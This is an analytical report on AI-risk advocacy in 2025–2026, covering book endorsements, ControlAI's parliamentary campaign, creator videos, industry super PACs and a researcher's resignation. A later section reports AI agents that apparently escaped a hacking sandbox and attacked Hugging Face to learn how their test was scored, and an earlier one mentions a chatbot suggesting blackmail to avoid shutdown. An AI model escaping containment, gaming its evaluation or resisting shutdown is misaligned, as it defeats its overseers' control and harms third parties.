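Advocates already had scientists on their side. For about a decade, wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take AI risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. That money created a pipeline of people into AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and government. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and founded a research non-profit, came to think that there was plenty of research on how AI could evade human control but too few people explaining it to the public. ControlAI (2026), a British non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, argued that governments will not make the sacrifices needed to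 stop it unless politicians and voters understand the danger.

Some advocates also suspected that they were the wrong people to explain the risk. The video essayist CJ the X, who has advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complains in Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* that the people who warn that AI might kill everybody use it more than anyone else CJ knows. Listeners who dislike the technology industry may see such people as part of it.

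### Praise for a book, in public and in private

Before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked a wide range of people to endorse it. An endorsement puts a person's reputation behind a claim, so the replies are some evidence of who was willing to agree in public. Soares (2025) describes the replies in unusual detail in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*.

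Cold emails to famous people such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies. The two writers did much better with eminent people they could reach through a distant acquaintance, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Most of this group gave a solid endorsement. Of about seven national security professionals, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they didn't have time.

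Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. Some officials praised the book privately, but no member of Congress who had done so would yet endorse it publicly. Soares also described a dinner at which the other guests raised only mild concerns with an elected official, such as AI helping Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a worry about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years.

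This looks like the gap between private and public opinion that Kuran studied, but it isn't clear when the officials were being candid. They might have hidden real worry from voters for fear of ridicule, or exaggerated their worry to be agreeable to the person who wrote the book. Soares acknowledges that people have suggested the second explanation to him. It is equally hard to tell why AI workers stayed silent. Some may have feared for their jobs, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger, which would be an honest reason not to endorse a book with that title.

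The replies from security professionals are encouraging for advocates, but there were only seven, and they were not a random sample. Even if only half of all such professionals would praise the book strongly, 23% of random samples of seven would include five or more who would.

Soares concluded that people respond well to blunt warnings. He had argued about this with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it was too timid, because nobody who believed that everyone might die would merely ask companies to file annual reports. He admits that the bill's failure fits both explanations. The endorsements surprised the friend, who still pointed out that blunt warnings might not have worked in 2023 just because they worked in 2025. One commenter on the post warned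 that people find it annoying when someone treats a contested belief as obvious.

### A growing list of parliamentarians

ControlAI sought the public commitments that Soares had not got from Congress. It started contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024 without knowing any of them. A year later it had more than 100 supporters, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff members did the briefing, and roughly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters went on to sign.

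ControlAI shows supporters' names and faces beside its *Campaign Statement* and invites other members of either House of Parliament to sign. The public list should make it easier for a backbencher who fears looking foolish to sign, because a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, and a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, are already on it. Replying to a reader of its impact report, ControlAI described its aim as common knowledge, "so people know that other people know about this risk".

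Someone could sign the statement without expecting extinction or wanting the ban that ControlAI seeks. The first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. Signatories themselves claim only that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should regulate the most powerful AI.

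lgonza and a co-writer compared the campaign with eight other British ones and ranked it at or near the top for speed. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare this conflict of interest. By their own figures, the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, or seven a month. ControlAI signed up about 46 MPs in 16 months, or three a month, and reached a higher total by including peers and devolved legislators. The comparison still does ControlAI some credit, because the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a cause that 61% of the public already supported.

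ControlAI's record fits steady recruitment through meetings better than it fits politicians copying one another. In a preference cascade, signatures should come faster as the list grows, but ControlAI gained about eight supporters a month in its first year and five a month over the next five months. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" in late July. Recruitment may have slowed because the staff had already reached the politicians who were easiest to persuade, or had moved on to other work.

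The list did help put the subject before Parliament. Two debates in the House of Lords followed, and in March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers order AI systems or data centres to shut down in an emergency. The AI industry had much better access to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

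Well-known supporters also bring their own concerns. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign, told Ahmed that superintelligence posed an existential risk. She also said that Britain was falling behind in AI development and should invest seriously in its own, which could leave a listener wanting more AI rather than less.

### Statements that join left and right

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the Center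 for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in May 2023, did not sign this one, which demanded much more.

Such an odd group might persuade people for two reasons. The more convincing one is normative influence. A conservative who sees Bannon's name learns that opposing superintelligence won't mark him as a liberal, and a liberal can take similar comfort from other names. This works even if no signatory knows anything about AI. The other reason is that people with so little in common seem to have reached their views independently, which would make their agreement stronger evidence. But a prince and a political strategist differ in their politics, not in their knowledge of AI, and both probably rely on the same few scientists.

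*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) applied the same idea to organizations. Its website displays 42 of them, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. The declaration's priorities include "Keeping Humans In Charge" and holding AI companies accountable. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Bannon, Bernie Sanders, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader fighting for the same thing.

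Union officials can influence their members' views on AI only if they talk to them about it. An endorsement doesn't show that they do, or that the members agree. The priorities are also broad enough that a union could sign out of concern for jobs and a church out of concern for human dignity. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

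The number of organizations on the list overstates how many reached their view separately. Four of them, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI and the Seismic Foundation, were already campaigning about AI. The Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty, whose institute endorsed the declaration, both sit on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations. The Coalition promises campaigns with messages "proven to move people from concern to action", although experiments on AI messages have mostly measured concern.

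### Conservatives and churches

The Alliance for Secure AI tries to reach Republicans through people who have worked for them. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, helped build the Tea Party movement and managed a campaign for the Texas senator John Cornyn. His wife Randan, who worked under Trump's first education secretary, leads the alliance's Faith Coalition. Before the November 2026 elections, they explained their approach to the podcast host Liron Shapira.

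Brendan Steinhauser believed that even trillions of dollars from technology companies would do little to change public opinion, because Americans don't trust those companies. He pointed instead to Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis, whose support can act as an elite cue to conservative voters. Shapira had no strong party loyalty, but he had given a small cue of his own by announcing that he was a Republican when he saw AI safety becoming associated with Senate Democrats.

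Randan Steinhauser tells believers that Christians have a duty to stand up for humanity because God made humans in his image. This argument doesn't depend on any forecast of AI progress, and it may be familiar even to Christians who have never heard of machine learning. Christians who trust that God controls history may see less to fear. Shapira asked whether slow coalition-building would produce action in time, and the Steinhausers defended it as a necessary step towards regulating superintelligence. They described a lot of interest, including more volunteers than they could handle, but gave no measurements of changes in conservatives' views.

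The most prominent religious messenger is Pope Leo XIV, who addressed humanity in the age of AI in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching. Bishops, priests and Catholic schools pass such teaching on, so people can hear it from someone they know as well as in the news. A parish priest then plays the role that a well-informed neighbour plays in the two-step flow described by Katz and Lazarsfeld.

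Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment suggests how much influence to expect. In a survey that autumn, 35% of American Catholics said his position had influenced their views on global warming, compared with 17% of all Americans. But people often misjudge what influenced them. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the encyclical and found that those who had heard of it were more politically polarized on climate change than those who had not. Conservative Catholics who knew about it tended to think the Pope less credible on the subject, apparently to resolve the conflict between their church and their party. An AI encyclical might do better as long as the parties have not taken firm opposing positions on AI.

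### People with an audience already

Online creators gave campaigners an audience they had failed to build themselves. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views combined when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on them in April 2026. A single paid collaboration with a creator had 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million. By January 2026 the group had worked on 14 videos with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers between them, though many people subscribe to several channels and most subscribers don't watch every video.

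Creators are supposed to bring an existing audience, and many of their viewers feel that they know them, so a warning may seem to come from a friend. But a creator can give a campaign reach without endorsing its message. Hank Green, the host behind SciShow, gave ControlAI an audience and some credibility through his channel, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he personally leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted viewers to hear a variety of views.

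Several programmes tried to produce more such videos. The Future of Life Institute set up an accelerator that had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in the San Francisco area supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of their output in that time be about AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, makes videos about AI and work for an audience that advocates' own channels seldom reach. About 70% of her viewers are women, and her audience includes people in East Africa and the African diaspora.

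The largest gathering was Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp that brought nearly 60 creators to Berkeley in July 2026. The writer Aella and Ronny Fernandez, who works at the venue, came up with the idea, and MIRI paid part of the cost. The creators lived there free for the month and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. The videos could be about anything as long as they were not needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed".

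The organizers worked hard to convince participants that they did not have to mention AI. Fernandez told Transformer that a fellowship like this becomes an indoctrination camp unless its organizers try very hard to prevent it. The organizers also reasoned that audiences trust creators who seem to be themselves, and that some participants might become famous and help later if the movement asked. The benefit would come through friendships, perhaps years later, so it is almost impossible to evaluate the bootcamp by counting views in July.

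One experiment on politics gives this reasoning some support. In 2024 Kirill Chmel, Eunji Kim, John Marshall and colleagues encouraged a random selection of several thousand mostly young Americans to follow progressive-minded creators for about five months. Participants' policy views moved somewhat to the left. Per political video, creators who rarely discussed politics were at least as persuasive as those who discussed it constantly. Nobody knows whether the same is true for AI risk.

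Competition for attention can also distort creators' warnings. Drew Spartz, whose channel covers AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a more lurid word based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

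### What the money bought

Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to put a value on such videos. They multiplied viewing time by three weights and then divided by cost:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa stands for how influential the audience is, Qf for how well the video conveys its message, and Qm for how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. By this measure, good channels delivered 150 to 300 minutes per dollar, compared with about eight for ordinary YouTube advertising.

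The comparison overstates the channels' advantage over advertising, because their scores include quality weights and the advertising figure does not. Robert Miles, the creator people in the movement named most often, had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for an estimated $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar, which is four times the advertising figure. A commenter reported that Miles's audience had received a weight of 12. That weight alone raises his score to about 380, almost 50 times the advertising figure.

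The underlying data were also uncertain. A creator of short videos replied that the figures for his viewing time and costs were wrong by factors of ten and three, respectively, and recalculated his score as 389, not 18. Chen and Abramovitch presented their work as a first attempt and said it should not cause large shifts in funding. Mox nevertheless used a figure of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to advertise a planned fellowship for 20 creators as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage".

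None of this measures what viewers came to believe. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the goal is action. Viewing time is also a doubtful measure of persuasion, since someone may watch for an hour because a video is entertaining or absurd. ControlAI's figures are closer to measuring action. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers. But some of these people were presumably worried before ControlAI reached them, and the published totals don't show how many came from a creator's video.

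A sponsor could test this fairly cheaply by commissioning several videos, randomly choosing which creators post first, and surveying each channel's regular viewers before the remaining videos appear. No campaign described here has published such a test.

### The industry's money and messengers

Much of the opposing money went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs have to name their donors. Non-profit advocacy groups, which can also spend on politics, usually don't name theirs, so critics call their funds dark money.

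Leading the Future, the largest of the industry's super PACs, started in August 2025. By February 2026 it had received $50 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who favoured a single national approach to AI regulation. The Los Angeles Times, citing Politico, reported that Meta had set aside another $65 million for two committees focused on state politics.

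Most of these advertisements appealed to what voters already cared about rather than trying to change their minds about AI. Leading the Future copied this strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, for which it had worked in 2024. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement recommended a Democrat in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The campaigns used party loyalties to elect sympathetic politicians, so their cost is a poor guide to how much the industry spent persuading people that AI is safe.

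Advocates of regulation had a super PAC network too. Public First, which is unrelated to the polling firm with the same name, received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic pledged $20 million to the network in February 2026, though it has stipulated that an associated non-profit must not spend Anthropic's donations on elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that the Public First and Leading the Future networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law.

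Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance and industry observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. If so, AI industry money had become a cue that could hurt the candidates who received it. The groups may also have preferred safe seats because they wanted the winners to be grateful to them.

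Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, tried to influence opinion on policy. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the group's plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign. By late August 2026 the group had about $50 million in cash and was preparing to advertise in favour of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

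It also tried to supply social proof by announcing more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements that asked people for their contact details, or about a dollar per name. The sign-ups show that messages about beating China and keeping jobs at home attract some people, but a politician would be mistaken to take the total for a spontaneous movement. ControlAI's messages to lawmakers also came through an organized campaign, although writing to a representative takes more commitment than leaving an email address.

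The evidence on paid influencers is more circumstantial. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified over 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to promote articles. The investigation traced shortened links that passed through a tracking address associated with Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. It found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, and only three of the promoted articles were cautious about the technology. Most posts did not disclose payment. One was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

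The links are good evidence that somebody tracked these posts for a campaign, but they don't show who paid for most of the posts, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic also has a position in the dispute because it belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes AI companies. A related report, *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, linked Leading the Future to anonymous accounts that mocked its opponents with lewd memes. One account, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers, and it began posting constantly about AI when that group started campaigning.

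### The same questions for both sides

Both sides depend on a few rich donors with an interest in the outcome. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put donations from AI developers and leading individuals at over $180 million for the 2026 elections. That total includes Anthropic's donations, so it doesn't measure spending against regulation alone. Advocates who warn about extinction have often relied on money from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who were also early investors in Anthropic. Critics in the industry argue that the rules these advocates want would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI. Anthropic says every AI company, including itself, needs more scrutiny.

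Campaigns devoted far less money to creators than to elections. The Future of Life Institute's $100,000 a month comes to $1.2 million a year, about 1% of what Leading the Future planned to spend in 2026. But AI safety institutions were also well funded, having received donations over the previous decade on the same scale as the super PACs' funds.

In the known examples, the advocates have a better record on disclosure, though with exceptions. ControlAI's sponsorship of SciShow was public, whereas most of the posts Model Republic traced had no label. But the Berkeley bootcamp's rules, as Transformer described them, did not require participants to tell viewers about their free lodging or MIRI's money. Transformer's own publisher trains and funds journalists who cover AI. American influencers have to disclose payment for promoting a product, but federal law doesn't clearly require the same for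 a political message.

Disclosure matters because payment distorts social proof. A viewer who hears the same opinion from three creators may treat it as three separate judgments, but if one organization paid all three, she has heard one organization's opinion three times. This is true whether the opinion is that AI might kill everyone or that regulation would let China win. The problem remains even when a creator sincerely agrees with the sponsor, because the sponsor picked creators who would agree.

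Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy endorsed the March 2026 declaration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to the opposing camps had polarized the field. She said policymakers now either embraced AI safety or pushed back against it, when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

The table shows what campaigners expected of each kind of messenger and how good the evidence is that such messengers change attitudes to AI risk. It includes ordinary people, whom the Team Human pledge would ask to speak up later in 2026.

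| Messenger | Claimed advantage | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | Expertise | Moderate. Surveys find high trust in scientists, but no published AI experiment isolates the speaker. |
| Security professionals and other eminent outsiders | Seriousness, with no AI product to sell | Weak. Soares reports many endorsements of one book, but no effect on readers. |
| Elected politicians | Make concern respectable to colleagues and voters | Moderate that briefings win signatures, on lgonza's figures. None on voters' attitudes. |
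| Celebrities and political opponents signing together | Attention, and permission for each party's supporters to agree | Weak. The theory is plausible, but nobody has isolated the effect. |
| Unions and civic groups | Members' existing loyalty | Weak. Endorsements don't reveal members' views. |
| Clergy and the Pope | Moral authority and regular personal contact | Weak for AI. Evidence from the 2015 climate encyclical is mixed. |
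| Online creators | Large audiences that feel they know the speaker | Strong for reach. One political experiment suggests persuasion, but none tests AI risk. |
| Influencers paid by industry-backed groups | Reassurance or criticism of regulation from a familiar voice | Weak. Model Republic found signs of payment, but nobody measured attitudes. |
| Friends, colleagues and neighbours | Likeness, and repeated contact from several people | Moderate in other fields, weak for AI risk. |

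## July to September 2026: incidents, an employees' letter and a resignation

Until the summer of 2026, people who warned about losing control of AI relied mainly on forecasts and laboratory tests. In July they could cite a real incident. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers had probably been its own AI agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

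People could accept that the agents had left their test and attacked another company without trusting anyone's forecast. But the breach supports some fears better than others. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, which is weak evidence that an AI system would try to kill anybody.

How much the breach should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would have been if AI were easy to control. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, and that a breach like this is three times as likely if they will as if they won't. Her odds should rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. A man who thinks careless companies would have had such accidents either way should hardly change his estimate.

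### Executives' warnings and a real incident

The opinion research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk when the details of the breach came out. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages they like.

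The first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the breach and reported a "sizable persuasive effect" on both groups. Many participants were horrified, and things that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

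Conservatives may have taken the executives' warnings for advertising. An accident that embarrassed the company responsible is harder to dismiss.

The comparison is still weak evidence. Engagious gives no participant numbers or dial scores, and focus groups usually have only about ten people each. Engagious also did not randomly assign participants to hear about the executives or the breach. The second script differed in other ways too. It included an open admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The claim that AI makes people dumber had gotten a weak response because users didn't think it applied to them, so the second script replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Either change could have made listeners more receptive to what followed. Engagious could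 have separated these effects by playing both scripts in the same week to randomly chosen halves of each group.

Most of the August participants had not heard of the breach before their session, though it had been public for about a month. So a dramatic event may have little effect on public opinion until somebody tells people about it and explains why it matters. This makes it hard to separate the influence of events from the influence of other people. The participants were reacting to a real event, but most learned of it from a script written to persuade them.

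In the first round, participants had supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch". Conservatives were warmer towards specific rules like these than towards "more regulation". A campaign that only wants such rules may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone.

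### A letter for colleagues to see

On 28 July, the day the first focus groups met, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies launched a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". An employee who thinks AI development is going too fast may know that a few friends at work agree with her, but not how many others do. She can see from a public list of names that at least that many people agree. Her colleagues can see the list too, and she knows they can, so it is harder to dismiss her as a lone crank. The Center for AI Safety published its list of experts in 2023 for much the same reason.

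The letter launched with so many names that the organizers must have collected them beforehand. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, the riot fails if nobody is willing to join second. Organizers who gather signatures privately can avoid this problem, because they can tell each person how many others have signed before any name becomes public. Someone who would sign only alongside 500 colleagues can be approached once that many have signed.

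The number of signatures doesn't show what share of employees agreed. The 1,100 signatures would represent 22% of employees if the companies had 5,000 between them, but 5.5% if they had 20,000. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or ignored the email. The letter isn't evidence that employees had changed their minds, since many may have held the same view for years. But the letter may have changed what they thought their colleagues believed, and so how safe they felt speaking up.

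### Coxon's thread

Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had joined that year from OpenAI, where he had worked since 2023. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal profile, describes him as a talented mathematician with almost no online presence. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher", and he wasn't known as especially vocal about safety.

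Just after 5 p.m. Pacific time on 8 September, Coxon posted a seven-post thread on X. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* translates a more hopeful passage, in which he said that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. But he thought preventing a global race might take costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

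Coxon mainly disclosed what other people believed. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that sides with his critics, points out that he revealed no memo and no hidden incident. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." He rejects the word "whistleblower" because, in his view, he only said publicly what AI researchers discuss privately. His thread thus offered social proof as well as a warning, by telling readers what the experts thought. His colleagues could confirm what he said about expert opinion just by agreeing with him.

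Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, replied 83 minutes after the thread began. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also reports that he admitted Anthropic did not yet have a plan. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, lists further support from Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, whom paddo describes as Anthropic researchers, and from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for "extreme caution".

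Two of these endorsements are weaker than paddo suggests. Benton had left Anthropic in late August, according to the Hindustan Times, and had been on the same British team as Coxon at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so he was a former employee who already knew Coxon. Pachocki's remark about caution also appears in reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an account of the Journal's first story about Coxon, so it may predate the thread and have been about AI progress in general.

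Amodei responded on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoes the employees' letter. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on more capable models. As paddo observes, Amodei could agree with Coxon without giving anything up and keep building. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

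### Why this resignation spread

Before Coxon, several researchers had left AI companies with public warnings, but far fewer people noticed. The table compares Coxon with three of them, using view counts from paddo and the newsletter Understanding AI.

| Researcher | When | What he said | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6 million |
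| William Saunders, OpenAI | 2024, to a Senate committee | He had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own | No figure |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril", from AI and other risks | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI companies are gambling with our lives | Over 170 million |

X counts each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for many views. Fortune (2026) seems to have overlooked this when it wrote of more than 100 million accounts. X's software also shows popular posts to more people, so small differences in early interest become large differences in reach. Even so, a post with 28 times as many views as Leike's needs some explanation.

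Recent events partly explain the reaction to Coxon's warning. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the Hugging Face breach and rapid progress in AI had made people more receptive to warnings than before. Fortune makes a similar argument about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, when ChatGPT was still a novelty and there was no public backlash for his warning to build on. By 2026, many Americans were also angry about data centres. This explains why Sharma's warning in February got less attention than Coxon's in September, but not why people seized on Coxon in particular. Benton left Anthropic after the breach too, and his departure didn't get a similar reaction, although it isn't clear that he gave a public warning before Coxon did. The focus groups also suggest that many Americans hadn't heard of the breach, so its main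 effect may have been to make journalists, politicians and heavy users of X more willing to pass a warning on.

Coxon's message also differed from those of safety researchers who had resigned earlier, as the table shows. Coxon named two companies, said that everyone might die and gave a date. Leike's best-known line was about a company's priorities. Sharma was vague about his reasons, and told people who asked that confidentiality agreements limited what he could say, as Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reports. So paddo is wrong to rule out the message as an explanation for the spread on the grounds that safety researchers had been resigning with the same one for two years. Plain language can't be the whole explanation, though, since Yudkowsky and Soares had put "everyone dies" in the title of a book a year earlier. The thread's success doesn't disprove Trippenbach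 and colleagues' finding that people rated extinction messages least compelling, because people also share things they find frightening, absurd or infuriating.

Coxon's position as an insider helped him reach people, but seniority doesn't explain why. Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, was more senior and reached fewer people. Coxon had been making models more capable, so nobody could say that he was paid to worry about AI. He also left before his first Anthropic shares became his to keep. Critics stressed how little time he had spent at the company. Axios put it at four months, while a journalist quoted in Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) said he could prove it was less than two. His short stay matters more for claims about how Anthropic is run than for what he said about his colleagues' fears,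 which Hubinger confirmed.

According to paddo, the thread spread because of Hubinger's confirmation. In earlier cases the companies' other employees had mostly kept quiet, but this time a senior colleague agreed and gave a number. The timing is consistent with this explanation. Hubinger replied within an hour and a half, and his post had 21.8 million views when the thread had 70 million, according to the copies in *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026). But the thread's popularity could instead explain the reply's views, since any reply to a hugely popular post gets many. Hourly view counts showing that the thread spread faster after Hubinger's reply would help settle the matter. Amodei's agreement came too late to explain much of the spread. The thread had passed 123 million views within a day, and 169 million by the morning of 13 September, the day he spoke to CNN.

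### The dispute over coordination

The remaining explanation is that an organized network spread the thread. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, argued that the thread looked like the start of a well-funded campaign for regulation (reproduced by PJ Media, 2026). The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared. The first three accounts to share the thread with a comment did so within 15 minutes and belonged to people at AI safety advocacy groups: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Thayer took these names from Grok, xAI's chatbot. The fourteenth account belonged to a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, which Dustin Moskovitz funds. Another of Moskovitz's charities had given Coxon a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022.

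Amuse on X adds that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who like Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, recommended 2025 grants of $516,000 to Encode AI and more than $2 million to the AI Futures Project. But the newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. According to the newsletter, David Sacks makes the narrower claim that the warning reached the public through an existing network of advocates.

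The narrower claim is well supported. The Journal's early story shows that Coxon had arranged publicity in advance. Its later profile reports that he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and that they quickly amplified what he said. Some of their organizations' funders have links to effective altruism. The claim that he decided alone rests on Coxon's word, and the Journal had itself taken part in the launch it described.

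When asked on Fox News whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, Coxon answered "Not at all." This is hard to reconcile with the profile unless asking for advice doesn't count as working with someone. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups about his plan that morning and asked them to share the thread. He calls this opportunistic coordination with the media rather than a mass political campaign, and says it is normal practice.

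Coordination explains the first 15 minutes much better than the following week. Advocates with the same donors had promoted warnings for years without achieving anything similar. If they could produce 170 million views at will, ControlAI's own YouTube channel would not have been stuck at about 8,000. Politicians' posts probably didn't drive the early spread either. Josh of Arc copied three, by Andrew Yang, Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Chris Deluzio, which together had fewer than 200,000 views when Coxon's first message had 70 million. According to Lambert, nobody involved expected what happened, and Coxon told the Journal he was surprised too.

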